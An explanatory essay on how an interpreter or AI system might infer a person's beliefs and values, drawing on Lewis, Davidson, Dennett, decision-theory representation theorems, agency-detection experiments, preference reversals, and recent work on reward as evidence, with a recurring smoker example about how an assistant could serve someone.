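The second principle, Charity, requires us to interpret Karl as believing and wanting what he ought to. Lewis suggested making this more definite by comparison with ourselves. Karl and the rest of us should share a way of learning that leads from experiences to beliefs, and a set of basic values that leads from beliefs to desires. Lewis later gave craving a saucer of mud for its own sake as an example of what Charity excludes.

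Together, the principles exclude the strange pairs of planner and reward that simplicity could not rule out. Rationalisation excludes the reading that Ruth always chooses the drink she likes least, and Charity excludes the reading that she values nothing at all. Lewis guessed that at most one reading of Karl would satisfy both principles perfectly. If none did, the best compromise would be correct, and if several tied, it would be indeterminate which of them was correct. But if very different readings tied, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the principles.

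Donald Davidson, with whom Lewis was arguing, started from Karl's language. Davidson's interpreter doesn't know what Karl's sentences mean, but can observe which of two sentences Karl would rather have true. From the pattern of these choices, the interpreter works out which sentences Karl believes, and then finds meanings that make as many of those sentences true as possible.

Davidson and Lewis also disagreed about what makes an interpretation correct. As Elliott explains, Davidson seems to think that having certain beliefs and desires just *is* being open to such an interpretation. Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are real inner states that cause behaviour. On his view, Karl might want fame although nothing he does suggests it, because he is in the state that makes most other people seek fame. If Lewis is right, evidence about other people bears on what Karl wants, and a learner that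 studies only Karl can miss his desire for fame.

Daniel Dennett holds that treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires is a strategy for predicting it, which he calls the intentional stance. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) applies this to a frog that snaps at a small metal ball. The frog may have been after a fly, after food, or after anything small and dark that moves. Dennett doubts that there is a definite answer, but he thinks that richer senses and more flexible behaviour leave fewer plausible answers. A frog that moves to another pond after catching too many metal balls is more plausibly after flies. People are far more flexible than frogs, so on Dennett's view the facts about what they want should be more definite.

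### Two readings of the same man

A representation theorem in decision theory shows that if a person's preferences obey certain rules, some set of probabilities and utilities would produce those preferences. This seemed to prove that an interpreter who knew Karl's preferences could calculate his beliefs and desires. *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, 2021) objects that the theorem Lewis and Davidson relied on, for Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, doesn't give a unique result, because preferences fix only the product of an outcome's probability and its utility.

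Suppose, with invented numbers, that Karl's firm is about to reorganise. Zero is the value of his prospects as they stand.

| What may happen to Karl | First reading: probability and value | Second reading: probability and value |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.30 and 1 | 0.45 and 0.67 |
| No change | 0.40 and 0 | 0.40 and 0 |
| The sack | 0.30 and −1 | 0.15 and −2 |

Both readings give the same products, 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and rank every piece of news about Karl's job in the same order. For example, the news that he will keep his job, with or without promotion, is worth 0.43 on the first reading and 0.35 on the second, and on both it ranks above no change and below a certain promotion. But on the first reading Karl thinks promotion is less likely than no change, while on the second he thinks it is more likely and dreads being sacked twice as much as on the first.

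The two readings can lead to different advice, so Davidson's comparison of such differences to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or centigrade fails here. Suppose an assistant knows that a bold proposal would raise Karl's chance of promotion by 15 percentage points and his chance of being fired by 10. On the first reading, making the proposal is worth 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 to him, so he should make it. On the second, it is worth 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, so he should keep quiet.

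Decision theorists can get a unique result by adding something to Jeffrey's theory, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that each addition creates a new problem for the interpreter:

- Leonard Savage's theory requires preferences about acts that have the same result in every state of the world, including one in which a meteorite has killed everyone. No real person comes close to meeting its requirements.
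- James Joyce adds facts about which of two things a person is more confident of. An interpreter can't read those off behaviour.
- Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. Someone may prefer "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" to "if it's beef, there will be beer", but no choice of meal would reveal this.

Elliott replies that Lewis never relied on preferences alone. The interpreter can also use what Karl has experienced, how experience normally changes people's beliefs, and what a person can sensibly believe before seeing any evidence. Suppose Karl has read that the firm promoted three people in ten and sacked three in ten in earlier reorganisations. Someone who learns from experience in the usual way would then have the beliefs described in the first reading.

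Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that to use this evidence, the interpreter would first have to know how Karl understood it and what he already believed. Elliott answers that the interpreter can work all of this out together, by looking for experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions that fit with one another, much as one solves simultaneous equations. The interpreter should also consider what Karl *would* do if he had other experiences. For example, a man who has never seen a clown can still be afraid of clowns, because he would run if he saw one.

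Elliott is convincing about what Lewis meant, and he is right that real interpreters use more than preferences. This doesn't give a programmer much to work with, though, since Lewis only sketched the limits on what people can sensibly believe and want. Karl may also be an optimist who read the firm's figures and thought they didn't apply to him. The second reading would then be the true one, and the easiest way to discover that is to ask him how likely he thinks the sack is. (*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises the same difficulty for anyone who hopes to read off the beliefs and desires of an AI system.)

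### When is there a goal at all?

Lewis's interpreter assumes that Karl acts for reasons, but some behaviour may have no goal. If Ruth takes the nearest jar every morning, whichever one that is, perhaps nothing she wants explains her choice.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation that addresses this. They compare describing a system as a device, which responds to its inputs by a fixed rule, with describing it as an agent, which does whatever best serves a goal. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, and saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heats when it's cold" and "tries to keep the room warm" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays Go well is easier to describe as an agent that wants to win than as a device, because the device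 description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

Starting with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the behaviour, and M_device is the same average for the device descriptions.

The researchers steered a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, a rule set each move based on the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. With 24 combinations of these and four possible moves, there are more than 100 trillion such rules. In the agent descriptions, the triangle wanted one of the balloons and took a shortest route to it. Both kinds of description allowed for slips.

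Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of an average probability, so lower is better, and a score one point lower means the behaviour is about 2.7 times as probable.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
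| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Most of the results match common sense. The straight route favours an agent by more than 900 to 1, and even the clumsy route is strong evidence of a goal, because a simple rule would rarely reach that balloon. Random movement fits both descriptions badly.

The result in the fifth row depends on the extra assumption that agents sometimes change goals. Without it, the agent's score was 92.1 instead of 30.3, and the same path made the triangle look like a device. The second row also depends on which goals the researchers allowed. They concede that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but their agents could want only balloons.

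Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that all such measurements have this problem. They say a goal-directedness score shows how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They mainly criticize a 2024 measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts a mouse in a maze as seeking cheese to the extent that assuming it wants cheese helps predict its movements. If the maze contains no cheese, every path serves the goal equally well, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that is searching from one that is wandering. If there is cheese, the mouse may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It is also unclear whether wanting cheese tomorrow counts as wanting cheese.

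Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights. But anyone could tell the networks apart by giving them data to sort, so the experiment is stronger evidence against this way of reading the weights than against there being a fact about each network's goal.

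Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this criticism, since they call their definition of agency relative. But some verdicts can still be better than others, even if they depend on modelling choices. A designer can vary the list of goals and the kinds of agent, and trust the verdicts that stay the same. An experimenter can swap the cheese for another piece and see whether the mouse still comes. Rajcic and Søgaard could always ask a more specific question about what the mouse wants, but an assistant can ignore a question if the answer would never change what it does.

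### Preferences that depend on the question

People are clearly agents, but they may have no settled preference until someone asks for one. In an experiment reported in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed 173 students pairs of gambles. One gamble in each pair offered a good chance of a small prize, and the other offered a small chance of a large one. The students chose a gamble from each pair and later put a price on each gamble separately. Of the students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier gamble in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

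A learner that saw only the choices would conclude that these students preferred the safer gambles, and one that saw only the prices would conclude the opposite. More data of the same kind would make each learner more confident. It isn't obvious that either is wrong, because nothing in the experiment makes choosing a better guide than pricing to what a student really wants.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites later work by Lichtenstein and Slovic to argue that preferences are not basic, but are constructed from reasons and values. In the paper's account, a person making a decision first evaluates the options in several ways, such as how kind, beautiful or healthy each one is. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and finally acts.

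This could explain the student's answers about the gambles. A student may care about both the chance of winning and the size of the prize throughout, but give the prize more weight when naming a price, because a price is also an amount of money. There would then be no fact about which gamble the student prefers independent of how the question is asked, but there would be facts about what the student cares about and how each question affects the weighing. An assistant could infer those facts by looking for the best explanation of the answers, and they would help it more than either ranking.

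The paper also argues that one number can't always represent what people value. Its example is someone who must choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. They may be unable to say which is better, yet not think the two are equally good. If they were equally good, an extra £100 a year in one of them should make the person prefer it, and it probably wouldn't. A learner that gives each country a number can't represent this. Rewards attached to single moments also miss values that depend on the past. A person who promised on Monday to phone her mother has a reason to do so on Friday, but a reward function that depends only on Friday's situation leaves out the promise.

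The paper grants that reward and utility functions are still useful, partly because they are compact, whereas a list of every comparison a person might make would be far too long to store and wouldn't help with anything new. One number per jar is probably enough to describe a shopper's preferences among jams.

### Making vague ends definite

Petersen thinks people can discover what they want even when their aims start out vague. He begins with an old argument that nobody can learn a final value, something they want for its own sake. On this argument, learning means correcting a mistake, which requires a standard. If someone corrects a supposedly final value by a further standard, that standard was their final value all along.

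According to Petersen, a final value can be so vague that making it more definite counts as learning. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge starts out hoarding money and ends up spreading good cheer. Petersen is content to say either that Scrooge acquired a new final value or that he always wanted to be happy and found out what happiness involves.

A person makes an end more definite by looking for coherence, the best overall fit among beliefs, desires and other commitments. Petersen compares this to planning the tables at a wedding. Some guests get on and others don't, so the planner looks for the arrangement with the least friction overall, and no guest's wishes are beyond question.

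He also discusses the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Petersen invents scores for three of the things Raiffa might have cared about:

| University | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard beats Columbia by 67 to 61 with weights of 5, 3 and 2, but loses by 69 to 61 with weights of 3, 3 and 4. Raiffa and his wife actually scored and weighted ten objectives. They then committed to the result in every way except formally, and waited a week to see how they slept.

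Petersen argues that people agonise over such choices because they think one balance would be better for them and don't know which. He takes this as a sign of a further value, something like happiness, that the separate scores only partly capture. The agonising is weaker evidence than he suggests. Someone can search hard for the best arrangement of tables and find two that are equally good. Raiffa might have slept well after choosing either university, because people adjust their other plans and hopes to fit the decisions they make. Coherence can therefore reduce the indeterminacy in a person's values without removing it.

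Petersen proposes starting a machine with many simple rewards, such as rewards for smiles, laughter, reports of happiness and lack of coercion, along with rules for balancing them. A machine rewarded only for smiles might fill the world with tiny smiling faces, but one that has to reconcile all the rewards may come to look for whatever underlies them. He admits that nobody knows the right mixture, and that people may get only one attempt with a very capable machine.

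*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers a more definite target. It argues that the brain's reward signals, such as the pleasure of sugar, are evidence about a hidden quantity called basic value, which the mind is trying to maximise. The paper compares this to vision, where light on the retina is evidence about the thing we want to know about, such as how far away a chair is. On this view, a woman who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, because she has learned something about its value that she hadn't learned from its taste.

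On this view, the target stays the same while people's estimates of it change, and some estimates can be mistaken. If the reward signals are right on average, simple trial and error will lead to the correct estimate. If they are systematically misleading, it won't. Suppose a doughnut's basic value to someone is −1 but the sugar signals +2 every time. Eating a thousand doughnuts will only make that person more certain that they are worth 2. (Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that explicit representations of value and reward in the brain can't be the whole story about a person's values.)

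De Font-Reaulx says that none of this requires values to exist outside the mind. He imagines Kurt, who does everything for the sake of holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if holiness does not exist. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes people's estimates of value accurate as a further question. He has therefore given a reason to think that people's minds aim at something, but he has not shown that there is a definite answer about what would satisfy them.

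### From explaining to serving

Even a complete and correct explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't settle what a machine should do for that person. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a smoker who wrongly thinks that smoking hardly affects his health. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 5 to him and he thinks the harm is worth −1, so smoking is worth 4 to him. But given how much he cares about his health, the real harm is worth −20, so smoking would be worth −15 to him if he knew the facts.

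The simplest form of inverse reinforcement learning would infer that the smoker finds smoking rewarding, and a machine that served this reward would order more cigarettes. Lewis's interpreter would find the pleasure, the concern for health and the false belief, but would stop there, because Lewis's theory covers what people believe and want and not how to help them. If a designer adds the rule "serve his present desires", the machine orders the cigarettes, whereas with the rule "serve his basic values" it warns him.

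Davidson's interpreter would leave the same choice open, but a machine that applied his kind of charity crudely could do harm. To give the man as many true beliefs as possible, it might assume that he knows the risk. The pleasure would then outweigh the harm only if he cared less than a quarter as much about his health as he really does, so the machine would have to conclude that he cares that little and would have no reason to warn him.

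If the man lights a cigarette whenever he pours a coffee, the method of Orseau and colleagues might classify this as the behaviour of a device. The machine should then treat those cigarettes as poor evidence of what he values, but it still couldn't tell whether he would like to break the habit.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* offers a reason to discount his present wish, because it ties people's preferences to how they would act if they were more thoughtful and better informed. But it argues that machines shouldn't aim at preferences at all, and that an assistant should follow the standards that everyone affected could agree on for its role. Most people would probably want the assistant to mention the risk and leave the decision to him.

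On Petersen's view, correcting the false belief would make the man's wish to smoke conflict with his wish to stay healthy, and a machine could help him find the way of living that best fits everything else he cares about. De Font-Reaulx's account of reward suggests treating the pleasure as misleading evidence and giving the man better evidence.

Each of these recommendations depends on a normative assumption, for example that informed wishes matter more than uninformed ones. People can reasonably reject that assumption. Someone may not want to hear about the risks of every pleasure. A 90-year-old smoker, for instance, may prefer to enjoy his cigarettes without warnings.

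On most of these views, telling the smoker in the example the truth is still a good first step. It takes little effort and leaves the decision to him. His response also gives the machine new evidence. If he stops, his concern for his health explains why. If he carries on, he may enjoy smoking more than he minds the harm, or he may want to stop and be unable to.

The machine can ask him which it is, but the way it asks may affect the answer. He might say that he doesn't want to quit, and then name a large sum that he would pay to be free of the craving, much as the students chose one gamble and put a higher price on the other. The machine should show him both answers and ask which he would like it to act on, rather than pick whichever suits its model.
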